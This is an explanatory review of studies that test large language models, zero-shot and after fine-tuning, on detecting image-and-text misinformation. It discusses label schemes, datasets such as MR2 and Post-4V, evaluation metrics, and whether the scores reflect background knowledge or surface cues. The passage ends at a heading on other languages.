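# Large language models as detectors of image-and-text misinformation: zero-shot performance and background knowledge

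## What the models are asked to do, and what counts as background knowledge

Multimodal misinformation is false or misleading content that combines text with pictures or video. Fact-checking organisations check posts for it by hand. Since the 2010s, computer scientists have also built programs to detect it, mostly by training a classifier on thousands of posts with known verdicts. General-purpose large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a verdict without any training on the task. A researcher supplies only the post and a few lines of instructions. Some of these models accept only text; those that also accept images are called *multimodal models*.

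On 18 October 2026, the day after a night of rioting in Paris, an account on X shared a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters. According to the post's text, which Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) reproduces, rioters had robbed the 80-year-olds and made them undress, and the photo showed them "being assisted by police after the incident".

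Anyone judging this post has to find out whether the robbery happened, whether the picture is a genuine photograph, and whether it shows the people and the night described in the text. The answers are not all the same. Lead Stories checked the picture with a detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that several companies' AI tools embed, and with OpenAI's own checking tool, and established that it was made with OpenAI software. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers also points to visible flaws, such as two background heads that merge and two figures who share one pair of legs. The picture is therefore fake and cannot show the couple.

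The robbery itself is harder to verify. A police-affairs consultant for the French broadcaster BFMTV mentioned such an attack on air on 17 October, but he had only read about it in a police message. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) therefore gives a two-part verdict that AI made the image and that no official report confirms the attack. Most tests of language models, by contrast, allow only one answer per post.

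### False text, borrowed photos, altered photos, generated images

In some posts, the *text is false* regardless of what the picture shows. For *MMMMM*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) used Community Notes, X's system for letting users attach corrections to posts, to collect 26,979 misleading posts with images. One post stated, in both its text and its attached graphic, that the Washington Wizards, a basketball team, had not won a playoff series since 1979, although they won one against the Atlanta Hawks in 2017.

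An *out-of-context image* is a real picture presented as showing something it does not. Lead Stories' *Photo Is NOT From World Trade Center On 9/11* (2026) traces a supposed picture of the 2001 attacks to a 2013 office fire in Lahore. An *altered image* is a real photo that someone has edited. Lead Stories' *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026) concerns a 2016 photo of a German politician with a shadow added to her upper lip. An *AI-generated image*, like the Paris couple, has no original. These types overlap. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) describes a 2016 London photo that was altered with AI and circulated as a scene from the October 2026 protests in Paris.

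In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted about 66,000 image posts from Community Notes and found 60.2% out of context, 23.3% altered and 16.3% AI-generated. These are shares of visual deception only, because the three categories don't cover false text beside a picture that isn't deceptive. Borenstein and colleagues used a broader scheme with 25 categories. Their largest group, with over 7,000 posts, consists of "slanted" images, which give a biased picture of the facts, and the next largest consists of images that play no deceptive part. Both teams had a multimodal model sort the posts using the users' corrections, then checked samples by hand. Agreement on images ranged from 91% to 95% for Chrysidis and colleagues, while Borenstein and colleagues, with many more categories, judged 79.3% of their model's labels correct. The exact shares are therefore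 uncertain, but fabricated and edited pictures are a minority in both collections.

This matters for what a detector has to do. Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of the field, write the verdict as a threshold on a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

s = h + aF + bD + cI

Here F measures signs of forgery in the image, D the disagreement between image and text, and I the signs of manipulative intent, such as loaded language or a dubious source. The term h stands for a check of the claim itself, including against outside information, and a, b and c are weights. For the Lahore photo, F is low because the photo is real, and D is low because a caption about a person falling from a burning tower fits a picture of a person falling from a burning building. Unless the wording gives it away, the verdict depends entirely on h. Comparing the picture with the text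 catches only cases where the two were carelessly matched, even though it seems central to the task.

### Rumour, non-rumour, unverified

In many tests, models label claims as true or false. Other tests use three labels, including those based on *MR2*, a 2023 dataset of English and Chinese posts with images. In this scheme, a *rumour* is a claim that someone has shown to be false or misleading, which is narrower than the everyday sense. A *non-rumour* is a claim that someone has shown to be accurate, though it can still look unlikely. For example, Annie Lab's *Cairo billboard to welcome Xi Jinping initially omitted ‘People’s’ from China’s name* (2026) confirmed that a viral image was a real news-agency photo of an Egyptian billboard that welcomed China's president but used Taiwan's official name for his country. An *unverified* claim is one that the available evidence does not settle.

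Fact-checkers use dozens of different verdicts, which have to be reduced to three labels. *MMIDR* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full conversion list. "False", "Altered Photo", "Out of Context" and "Missing Context" all become rumour, "True" and "Mostly True" become non-rumour, and "Unproven" and "No Evidence" become unverified. Some of the conversions are debatable. "Partly False" counts as rumour and "Partially True" as non-rumour, though two fact-checkers could easily give those verdicts to the same claim. "Baseless" and "Myth" count as unverified, though most readers would probably take them to mean false. A model can therefore be marked wrong on such posts even if it has assessed the claim correctly.

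The labels rumour and non-rumour describe the claim, whereas unverified describes the state of the evidence on a given date. If rioters did not rob the couple on 17 October, that will not change. When Summers wrote on 26 October, the Paris prosecutor's office had said that there were no reports of the attack. If a victim came forward later, the right label for the text would change from unverified to non-rumour, although nothing about the night itself had changed. A model cannot determine from the post alone how far anyone has got in checking it.

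The label for the Paris post also depends on which claim it applies to. The robbery alone is unverified, but the post as a whole, which presents the picture as a photograph of the victims, is a rumour.

### Two ways to give a model a picture

A text-only model can't process images, so Wang and colleagues used two programs to turn each image into text. BLIP-2 writes a one-line caption, and PaddleOCR extracts any words that appear in the image. The model is then given the post's text, the caption and the extracted words.

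In one example, a post included a photo of soldiers lying bound hand and foot, supposedly Indian soldiers at the border with China. Other people had shared similar material as Indian troops beating a captured Chinese soldier, so the question was whose soldiers these were. The machine caption, "soldiers lay on the ground while others stand around them", doesn't mention uniforms, rope or landscape, and PaddleOCR found only what looks like a user name and a number. The language model therefore received none of the visual details that might have settled the question. The method does much better on pictures that consist mainly of writing, such as the Wizards graphic or a screenshot of a headline, because the extracted text contains nearly the whole claim.

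A multimodal model receives the picture itself as input. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens (pieces of text), and the model processes the picture and words as one sequence. MiniGPT-v2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), works this way.

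Uniforms and rope can survive that process, but fine detail often does not, because the encoder has a limited number of tokens for the whole picture and a malformed hand takes up very little of it. Ai and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained to match images with text are weak on negation, on which property belongs to which object, and on spatial relations. Such a model could miss the contradiction between a text saying that no police came and a photo full of police. Even a model that perceives fine detail well may fail to identify generated images. Chrysidis and colleagues found that both multimodal models and specialised detectors grew worse at telling generated images from authentic ones as the generators improved.

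Captions and visual tokens don't record when a photo was taken or where it appeared before, so both methods lose the history that exposes a borrowed photo. They also lose invisible watermarks, which ordinary image encoders aren't trained to read. The fact-checkers in the Paris case needed separate tools to detect the watermark.

### What a correct answer can rest on

A model could correctly label the Wizards post a rumour in any of three ways, and its score would be the same in each case. It may have used *background knowledge*, meaning facts about the world that it absorbed in training and can use without looking anything up, such as the result of the 2017 series. It may have used *evidence*, meaning material from outside the post that it receives along with the post, such as a list of playoff results that the researcher pasted into the prompt. Or it may have used *surface cues*, such as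 tone, spelling, capital letters, the name of the account or the exclamation mark at the end of this post. Surface cues accompany falsehood often enough to be useful, but they have no bearing on whether this particular claim is true.

Detection research used such cues long before language models. Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022), in *PHEMEPlus*, describe one line of work that judged rumours by the posts, how they spread and the users involved, and another that checked claims against Wikipedia or trustworthy news articles. They combined the two and found that web evidence improved rumour verification. Ai and colleagues keep style and source in their formula, under intent, but add that a high intent score alone is not conclusive. For example, the Cairo billboard looked like a hoax, and a model that judged it by appearance would have got it wrong.

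Researchers can remove the evidence by running a *closed-book* test, in which the model sees only the post. Even then, the score can reflect both background knowledge and surface cues, which makes it hard to answer Wang and colleagues' question of whether language models "possess sufficient background knowledge to detect multimodal misinformation". A high score might be due to cues, and a model that has the relevant fact can still score low because of a poor caption or an unfamiliar set of labels. Experiments that change one factor and keep the others fixed are more informative.

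Wang and colleagues tested their models *zero-shot*, meaning that the models saw no solved examples and their parameters were not adjusted for the task. The prompt explains the task, lists the permitted labels and presents the post. A zero-shot prompt can still contain evidence, and the one in *MMIDR* has room for search results, with a warning that they may be irrelevant. The model may also have encountered the claim in training. If a fact-checker published a debunking years ago, that article may have been in the training data.

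Whether a model's training data could cover an event depends on the *training cutoff*, the date after which the data contain little or nothing. *XFacta* (2025), a dataset of posts from X, uses only material dated after January 2024, later than the October 2023 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suits testing that model on fresh claims. Borenstein and colleagues, who needed a well-informed annotator, instead chose a model released well after their newest posts, partly because its training data would plausibly cover the events that the posts were about.

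Some of a model's background knowledge can still help it judge claims about events after its training cutoff. Summers reports France 24's observation that a street bollard in the fake Paris picture does not match the type usual in the city. A model could have learned many years earlier what Paris bollards look like, but it could not have learned what happened to an elderly couple in October 2026 from training data that end before that month.

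### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the majority baseline

*Accuracy* is the share of posts that a model labels correctly. Most papers report it first, but it makes a model look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. Here is an invented test of ten posts: seven rumours, two non-rumours and one unverified claim. Each row shows an imaginary model's answers for the posts with one of these labels.

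| Correct label | Answered rumour | Answered non-rumour | Answered unverified | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour (7 posts) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Non-rumour (2 posts) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Unverified (1 post) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 0 |

The model is right on eight of the ten posts, so its accuracy is 80%. *Precision* is how often the model is correct when it uses a given label. Here, seven of its nine "rumour" answers were correct. *Recall* is the share of posts with a given label that the model finds. Here, it found one of the two non-rumours. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The model never answered "unverified", so its precision for that label is undefined and by convention counts as zero.

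*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores over the labels, each counting equally however few posts it has. In the example it is (0.88 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or about 0.51. An accuracy of 80% looks respectable, while 0.51 reflects the fact that the model misses half the true stories and has no use at all for one of its three labels. (Where a model gives a probability in place of a label, researchers can use squared-error scoring.)

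The *majority baseline* is the accuracy reached by always giving the most common label. In the invented test, answering "rumour" for all ten posts gives 70% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.27, so the model, at 80% accuracy, gets one more post right than the baseline. Real test sets are often lopsided too. In the one that Wang and colleagues used, 608 of the 1,309 posts are unverified, so always answering "unverified" would give 46.4% accuracy.

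## Sorting posts into rumour, non-rumour and unverified: the first zero-shot test

The 1,309 test posts come from *MR2* (2023), a dataset that Xuming Hu and four colleagues built for rumour detectors that can look things up on the web. In March 2024 Wang and colleagues used it to test whether language models know enough to detect misinformation that mixes text and pictures, which nobody had explored before as far as they knew. Their two models scored around 50%, and they concluded that even powerful models may lack the background knowledge for the task. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the scores are out of date. The scores also support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

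### Where the posts and labels come from

MR2 contains 14,700 posts, with English posts from Twitter and Chinese posts from Weibo. Li and Sun (2026), in *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features*, treat the English and Chinese posts as separate datasets. Wang and colleagues merged them into one dataset of 12,493 posts, with 11,184 for training and 1,309 for testing.

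Each post comes with evidence from two kinds of search. Wang and colleagues ran the picture through Google's reverse image search and kept the titles and descriptions returned with similar images, which they call *textual evidence*. They also used the post's words to search for pictures, which they call *visual evidence*, although they convert these pictures into text for a text-only model. The reverse image search can expose a borrowed photo that fits its caption. Li and Sun say they added outside evidence because of such superficially consistent posts.

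Some of this evidence contains the answer. One Chinese post says that a woman in Tianjin helped an old man after a fall, paid 3,000 yuan for his treatment and then faced a demand from his children for 10,000 more. The search results include a comment lamenting that this widely shared story is fake, so a model that reads it needs no background knowledge of the case to classify the post. In their paper on *M4FC*, a newer fact-checking dataset, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) list MR2 among the datasets with leaked evidence, meaning material that fact-checkers wrote or that appeared after the claim. MUSMA's overview, *Multimedia Fact Checking Datasets*, marks leakage in MR2 only as possible.

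The table that converts fact-checkers' verdicts into labels assigns 63 verdicts to rumour, counting variants such as "Hoax" and "Hoax!" separately, but only ten each to non-rumour and unverified. Besides the doubtful cases already mentioned, "Mixture", "It's A Joke" and "Flip-flop" all become rumour. Fact-checkers use "Flip-flop" for politicians who change their position, which need not involve a false statement.

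Fact-checkers seldom write about true claims, so many dataset makers take pictures and captions from reputable news outlets and count them as true. Geng and colleagues include MR2 in this group. They warn that news images can differ from online misinformation in content, resolution and topic. A model might then separate rumours from non-rumours by recognising the look of news agency pictures.

The unverified posts are harder to account for. Wang and colleagues' version of MR2 has 5,808 of them and only 2,672 rumours, but rumours should be by far the largest group if the labels came from fact-checkers' verdicts alone. Verdicts such as "Unproven" seem unlikely to have produced all the unverified posts. Wang and colleagues do not explain where these posts came from, and MUSMA lists only fact-checking websites and human annotation as the origin of MR2's labels.

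The answer affects how to read every score below. If fact-checkers investigated these claims and could not settle them, the posts should look much like the rumours, and a model would have to know how the investigation ended to tell them apart. If nobody investigated the claims, the posts may differ from the rumours in topic, tone or source, and a model could recognise them without knowing anything about the claims. The counts make the second case more likely but do not establish it.

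### The prompt and the scores

Wang and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a closed-source model that then powered ChatGPT, and the open-weight MiniGPT-v2. In the prompt, they gave each model the post and the evidence, then asked it to explain its decision and choose a label.

The prompt lists the three labels without defining them. In everyday English, a rumour is a story that nobody has confirmed, which is close to MR2's "unverified" category. A model could therefore assess a claim's status correctly and still choose the wrong label.

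The next table gives the zero-shot results in percent, with two kinds of guessing for comparison. Recall and F1 appear to be averages that count each label equally, since recall weighted by the number of posts with each label would equal accuracy.

| Model or method | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all evidence | 48.89 | 42.04 | 41.56 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no textual evidence | 49.89 | 42.25 | 41.18 |
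| gpt-3.5-turbo, no visual evidence | 49.73 | 40.42 | 38.30 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no evidence | 36.75 | 32.48 | 32.94 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 53.72 | 53.38 | 52.52 |
| Always "unverified" | 46.4 | 33.3 | 21.1 |
| Random guessing in proportion to the labels | 36.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The baselines are calculated from the label counts in the test set, which has 421 non-rumours, 280 rumours and 608 unverified posts. Always answering "unverified" finds every post with that label and none of the others, so the average recall across the three labels is (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33.3%. Always giving either of the other labels produces the same average. The last row is for random guessing, with "unverified" chosen 46.4% of the time, "non-rumour" 32.2% and "rumour" 21.4%. These guesses are right on 0.464² + 0.322² + 0.214² of the posts, or about 36.5%.

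Without evidence, gpt-3.5-turbo did almost exactly as well as this random guesser. Its macro recall was slightly below the score from giving every post the same label. Its average precision was 38.54%, a little better than the guesser's 33.3%, but this is weak evidence that it knew anything about the claims.

Evidence raised the accuracy by 12 points, but the model with all its evidence still got only 32 more posts right than it would have by labelling all 1,309 "unverified". Its higher recall and F1 show that it did more than repeat the common label. But the evidence includes material like the comment on the Tianjin story, so a score below 50% suggests that the model often failed to use the evidence it was given.

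Accuracy rose by about a point when Wang and colleagues removed either kind of evidence. They suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo had trouble processing so much material. They may be right, but a point is only 13 posts, and with a test set of this size the sampling error on each score is about 1.4 points. Without visual evidence, accuracy was higher than with all the evidence but recall and F1 were lower, which would happen if the model had labelled more posts "unverified".

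Wang and colleagues then varied the number of search results from one to ten and got the highest accuracy with six, counting both kinds. This peak should also be treated with some caution because they found it on the test set itself, and the best score among many settings will be partly due to luck. Li and Sun likewise report that the number of pieces of evidence markedly affects their own trained detector. In Wang and colleagues' test, gpt-3.5-turbo did not reach MiniGPT-v2's 53.72% with any amount of evidence.

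### Did the models lack knowledge?

A hypothetical model that labelled every rumour and non-rumour in the test set correctly, but never used the "unverified" label, would get 421 + 280 = 701 posts right and the 608 unverified ones wrong. Its accuracy would be 53.6%, marginally lower than MiniGPT-v2's, though its macro recall would be 66.7%, well above MiniGPT-v2's 53.38%. A model with complete knowledge of the facts could therefore score around 50% accuracy on this test if it didn't use the third label as MR2's makers do.

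gpt-3.5-turbo may not have separated "rumour" from "unverified" as MR2 does. Wang and colleagues later gave it the correct labels and asked it to justify them. For the photo of the bound soldiers, labelled rumour, it cited "uncertainty and conflicting information surrounding the photo", which under MR2's scheme is an argument for "unverified". It also proposed "Altered Image" as a more specific verdict, although the evidence Wang and colleagues print for this post concerns whose soldiers they were and does not mention any editing.

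The captions are another obstacle because they can omit the decisive detail, as with the bound soldiers. Longer captions may not solve this. Li and Sun chose a program that writes short ones because, they argue, large generative models tend to produce wordy descriptions that stray from what the picture shows.

MiniGPT-v2 received the pictures themselves, and Wang and colleagues take its higher score as a sign that original images help. They may well help, but this comparison cannot show it, because MiniGPT-v2 and gpt-3.5-turbo also differ in size, training and maker. MiniGPT-v2 might have done just as well from captions. For the same reason, the result is little evidence of how open-weight models compare with closed-source ones.

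A fairer comparison would have tested MiniGPT-v2 against LLaMA2, an open-weight language model, running on captions. MiniGPT-v2 feeds its visual tokens into LLaMA2, so the language model would have been nearly the same in both. Wang and colleagues left LLaMA2 out of the zero-shot test because it did not follow the instructions well enough.

Newer work also changes the model and the input at the same time. *MRAFnd* (2026) reports zero-shot accuracy on Weibo posts of 75.31% for GPT-4o, which it treats as a text-only model, and 78.16% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open-weight multimodal model. The paper credits the difference to the pictures, though the models differ too. On two other datasets the gap is between one and two points.

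Wang and colleagues' cautious conclusion may be right about gpt-3.5-turbo, whose closed-book score gives no sign of useful knowledge. But a model that had the facts and misinterpreted the labels could produce a similar score. Wang and colleagues move towards that explanation a page later, when they credit the "inherent robust background knowledge" of language models for the results after training.

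### Training on the same posts

Wang and colleagues next trained LLaMA2 and MiniGPT-v2 on the 11,184 posts in the training set using LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones. In the full version of their system, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote an explanation for each training post, and the smaller models learned to reproduce the explanation and then state the label. In two simpler versions, the models learned to give only the label, in one from the post and its evidence and in the other from the post alone.

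| Input and output | LLaMA2 accuracy | MiniGPT-v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone; label only | 95.57% | 94.19% |
| Post and evidence; label only | 95.83% | 95.95% |
| Post and evidence; explanation, then label | 93.63% | 94.04% |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained three smaller systems that don't use a large language model. The simplest combines BERT, an older language model, with ResNet, an image classifier, and reached 75.40%. CAFE, which weighs text and image by how ambiguous their relation is, reached 78.69%. COOLANT, which learns to align images with text, reached 82.97%.

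Each large model scored about two points lower when it had to give an explanation as well as a label. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because giving only a label is easier, and because their training rewards a close match with the teacher's whole text without giving extra weight to a correct label.

The teacher model's explanations are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues put the correct label in the prompt and asked why it was correct. They praise the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for picking out the comment that called the Tianjin story fake, but the prompt had already labelled the story a rumour. Without the labels, the model classified fewer than half of the posts correctly.

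The trained LLaMA2 also labelled the Tianjin post a rumour, but its explanation missed the comment. It wrote that the evidence kept repeating "Sina Visitor System", which looks like the title of a Weibo access page that the search had collected by mistake, and that nothing clearly supported the story. It listed "Unverified" among its suggested verdicts but answered "rumour". The label is correct, but the explanation fits "Unverified" better. This suggests that the model had not learned that the story was false, though it is only one case and a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

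LLaMA2's score of 95.57% with only the post is the most surprising figure. The model received a caption and any extracted words instead of the picture itself. Adding evidence produced only about three more correct answers out of 1,309. One possible explanation is that the model already had the relevant knowledge, and training taught it what the three labels mean. The zero-shot test would then have measured mainly the wording of the prompt. This would also explain why LLaMA2 beats BERT by 20 points, since it had learned from far more text about the world.

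The results for unverified posts do not fit that reading well. LLaMA2 made 58 mistakes in total. Even if all of them were on unverified posts, it still labelled 550 of the 608 correctly, or 90%. Neither general knowledge nor what a post says reveals whether fact-checkers have settled its claim. LLaMA2 might have memorised a few published investigations, but probably not hundreds that ended without a result. Something else in the posts must have indicated the label.

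MR2's collection method could have left such traces. If the non-rumours came from news outlets and the unverified posts from some other part of social media, a model could learn to tell the sources apart. Even BERT with ResNet, which lacks large-scale world knowledge, reached 75.40%, 29 points above the majority baseline. The larger models may simply have been better at picking up the same cues.

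The division into training and test posts may also have helped LLaMA2. Geng and colleagues say they divided MR2 by event, which should keep posts about the same story from appearing in both sets. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they kept this division. Their test set contains 10.5% of the posts under each of the three labels. Such equal shares are easy to get by dividing the posts label by label, but harder to get while keeping whole events together. If posts about the same event did end up in both sets, LLaMA2 could have answered some of the test questions by remembering the training set.

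Surface cues and repeated stories therefore explain more of the 95.57% than background knowledge does. Knowledge may have helped with the rumours and non-rumours, but the figure can't show how much. Finding out would require testing the trained models on posts from a different collection.

### Newer models on MR2

*ExDR* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to that test by running five open-weight multimodal models on 3,295 English posts from MR2. It removed two of the main obstacles in the 2024 experiment, because the models see the pictures and choose only between "real" and "fake", with no label for unverified posts.

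The scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a guess is more likely to be right with only two labels. In Wang and colleagues' version of MR2, non-rumours make up 60% of the posts with a definite verdict. If the balance is similar here, always answering "real" would score about 60%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Zero-shot | With selective retrieval | Trained on AMG, no retrieval |
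|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 53.8 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 58.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 62.8 | 66.9 | 68.4 |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion | 66.6 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 66.9 | 68.5 | 72.1 |

In the zero-shot column, two of the models fall short of 60%, and the best exceeds it by seven points, about the same margin by which MiniGPT-v2 beat its own baseline in 2024. In both families with two sizes, the larger model does better. The posts were still hard to classify, despite real pictures and a simpler choice of labels. This lends some support to Wang and colleagues' suspicion about missing knowledge, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues tested no closed-source model.

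For the second column, ExDR retrieves posts with known verdicts from AMG, another collection of real and fake news with 5,022 posts, and shows them to the model as examples. The test is therefore no longer strictly zero-shot. ExDR does not search the web for facts about the claim, so any improvement comes from seeing the verdicts on similar posts.

The procedure starts with the model's own answer and explanation. ExDR computes three measures of confidence. The first compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels:

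confidence = |(log p_real − log p_fake) / (log p_real + log p_fake)|

The first measure is 0 when the labels are equally likely and about 0.91 when the model puts 90% on one and 10% on the other. The second is the share of the ten likeliest words at the verdict's position that agree with the verdict. The third is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the explanation. If all three fall below set thresholds, ExDR retrieves one post that seems to involve the same kind of deception and one with the opposite verdict, and the model answers again.

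LLaVA accounted for most of the benefit, gaining 15 points. The other four models changed by between −0.1 and +4.1 points, and F1 fell for three of them. When Ding and colleagues instead retrieved examples for every question by text similarity, four of the five models got worse, and the smaller InternVL fell from 58.2% to 40.5%.

The confidence measures predicted errors poorly on MR2. The smaller Qwen model's first answers were wrong for 37.9% of the posts that triggered retrieval, compared with 37.2% of all posts, so choosing posts at random would have worked almost as well. The larger InternVL model's first answers were wrong for 29.9% of the posts that triggered retrieval and 33.4% of all posts, so they were slightly more accurate when its measured confidence was low. The measure was clearly informative only for LLaVA, whose error rates were 57.6% and 46.2%, respectively. Ding and colleagues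 had set the thresholds on AMG, which may partly explain these results.

The last column helps show what the models learn from training. After training on AMG, the five models scored between 84.2% and 86.0% on other AMG posts, an improvement of 17 to 27 points. The same training raised their scores on MR2 by only 5 to 11 points, which fits the drop in performance that trained detectors often show on new data. Part of what the models learned was evidently useful beyond AMG, perhaps a better sense of what "fake" covers, but the larger part was not. It is difficult to see why knowledge of the world, once training had brought it out, would help with one collection and mostly fail on the other.

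## True-or-false tests with no outside evidence

A closed-book test with only "true" and "false" as labels avoids two complications of MR2, the search results and the "unverified" category.

In March 2024, the same month as Wang and colleagues' paper, Geng, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues ran what they believed was the first such test on real claims, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking*. They hypothesized that a multimodal model trained on enough data could be a "sufficient substitute for retrieving evidence". Searching takes computing power and often goes wrong, so a model that already held the relevant facts would save fact-checkers a step.

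### Four sets of claims and one prompt

Three of the four test sets are samples from older datasets. *Fauxtography* supplied 400 claims about pictures from Snopes, a fact-checking site, and the news agency Reuters. *COSMOS*, made for studying out-of-context images, supplied 480 from Snopes and news outlets. *MOCHEG* consists of text claims from Snopes and PolitiFact with pictures attached as evidence. Geng and colleagues kept 504 of its claims that were about a picture, after discarding images with words like "fake" written across them.

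OpenAI could have trained GPT-4V, the closed-source model in the study, on the published fact-checks for all of these. Geng and colleagues therefore built a fourth set, *Post-4V*, from 186 claims in Snopes articles that appeared after the model's release on 26 September 2023.

The test sets exclude claims that fact-checkers had marked "Mixture" or "Unproven". Every remaining claim has a definite answer, which makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out some of the hardest cases in real fact-checking. Each set has roughly equal numbers of true and false claims.

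Geng and colleagues asked whether the claim was true and requested a verdict, an explanation with step-by-step reasoning, and a confidence level in percent. They sorted the replies into four groups. "True" and "False" replies are complete and give a firm verdict. "Uncertain" replies contain a phrase such as "cannot verify", even if they also give a verdict. "Deny" replies lack at least one of the three requested parts. These include outright refusals, where GPT-4V wrote that the content might violate a policy, and replies that give a verdict but omit only the percentage.

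Overall accuracy is the share of all claims, across groups, that received a correct verdict. The next table gives this percentage for GPT-4V and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model. The last column shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version answered "true".

| Test set | Majority baseline | GPT-4V | LLaVA-13b | "True" replies from LLaVA-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
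| Fauxtography | 50.0 | 82.1 | 52.3 | 337 of 400 |
| COSMOS | 50.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 | 449 of 480 |
| MOCHEG | 53.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 | 409 of 504 |
| Post-4V | 56.5 | 73.7 | 55.9 | 157 of 186 |

LLaVA-7b gave 1,352 firm "true" answers and 20 firm "false" ones. Nearly all its other replies were incomplete. It mostly agreed with whatever the prompt asked, so its score is very little evidence of its knowledge. LLaVA-13b answered "false" more often, but clearly beat the baseline only on COSMOS. InstructBLIP, another open-weight model, reached 74.4% there, not far below GPT-4V. As with MR2, the style of news outlets' captions may have helped. But Fauxtography also mixes news and fact-checks, and LLaVA-13b did little better than guessing on it.

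GPT-4V scored well above the baseline on all four sets. Its lowest score was on Post-4V, about ten points below its MOCHEG score. Post-4V has only 186 claims, which gives a sampling error of about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Leaked verdicts may have raised its scores on the older sets, or the newer claims may have been harder.

The published counts imply that on COSMOS, MOCHEG and Post-4V, GPT-4V's firm verdicts were right about 86% of the time, while its uncertain or incomplete replies contained a correct verdict only about 55% of the time. On Fauxtography, the two kinds of reply were about equally reliable.

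### What background knowledge looks like in an answer

Fauxtography includes the false claim that a photograph shows Barack Obama holding a T-shirt with the slogan "Michelle Obama 2020". LLaVA-13b answered "true" with 90% confidence, because the picture does show him holding that shirt. GPT-4V answered "false" with 95% confidence. Its reasons were that the original photograph showed a different shirt and that Michelle Obama never had an official campaign in 2020.

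Neither reason is visible in the picture. The second is general knowledge about American politics, but the first is much more specific. GPT-4V wrote that the image "has been proven to be digitally manipulated", which sounds like a published fact-check, so it may have been repeating someone else's verdict. That would still help when an old hoax comes back, but not with a new one.

Post-4V reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a Snopes article that is new to GPT-4V can be about a photograph that has been famous for decades. One true claim in Post-4V concerns a 1969 photograph of the software engineer Margaret Hamilton next to a stack of code for the Apollo moon missions. GPT-4V recognised the picture and described her work, while LLaVA-13b described "two women" beside a pile of books and answered "false".

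A correct verdict can also come with false facts. GPT-4V rightly rejected a claim that a photo showed the former French minister Najat Vallaud-Belkacem as a young girl, but it said Terri Gold had taken the photo in Yemen in 1998. Giacomo Pirozzi had taken it in Morocco for UNICEF. GPT-4V also recognised that a group of supposed Vietnam veterans were film actors, but it said the film was *Platoon* instead of *Tropic Thunder*. Both answers count as fully correct in the accuracy figures.

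In other cases, GPT-4V answered wrongly even with correct facts. A true claim described a photo of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame with the Eiffel Tower directly in the background. GPT-4V used the correct distance between the two buildings, about four kilometres, but rated the claim false with 95% confidence. A photographer standing in the right place can easily line them up. GPT-4V also described a dog's burn scars in another photo as looking painted or digitally altered, again with 95% confidence.

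Geng and colleagues read the explanations GPT-4V gave for its wrong answers and assigned each error a cause. "Lack of knowledge" accounted for 59% of the errors on Fauxtography, 73% on MOCHEG, 80% on COSMOS and 85% on Post-4V. The category is broad, since it includes any answer based on trivial or incomplete information. Even so, these figures are evidence that stored knowledge is not an adequate substitute for a search, and Geng and colleagues suggest that extra evidence could improve the results.

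### Rewording the question

Geng and colleagues had ChatGPT write five alternative versions of the prompt, then tried all five on LLaVA-13b and two on GPT-4V. On Fauxtography, LLaVA's accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 63.0%, a difference of 14.5 points, while GPT-4V's varied by 5.8 points. On COSMOS, LLaVA's accuracy varied by 14.1 points and GPT-4V's by 1.5. They concluded that LLaVA is highly sensitive to the prompt and that GPT-4V is fairly consistent.

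The MOCHEG results complicate this, because GPT-4V's accuracy varied by 7.9 points across prompts and LLaVA's by 6.0. LLaVA was also tested with six prompts, counting the original, and GPT-4V with only three, so an extreme score was more likely for LLaVA by chance alone.

Rewording the prompt most clearly changed which answer LLaVA gave more often. On Fauxtography, it gave 286 "true" and 98 "false" verdicts with the original prompt, but 170 and 223 with one of the alternatives, although its knowledge of the claims was the same. On COSMOS, LLaVA reached 80.4% with the best wording, level with GPT-4V's 80.0% under the original prompt, so the prompt may account for a good part of the gap between the models on that set. On MOCHEG, however, LLaVA's best result was 62.3%, 13 points below GPT-4V's worst.

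### Other languages

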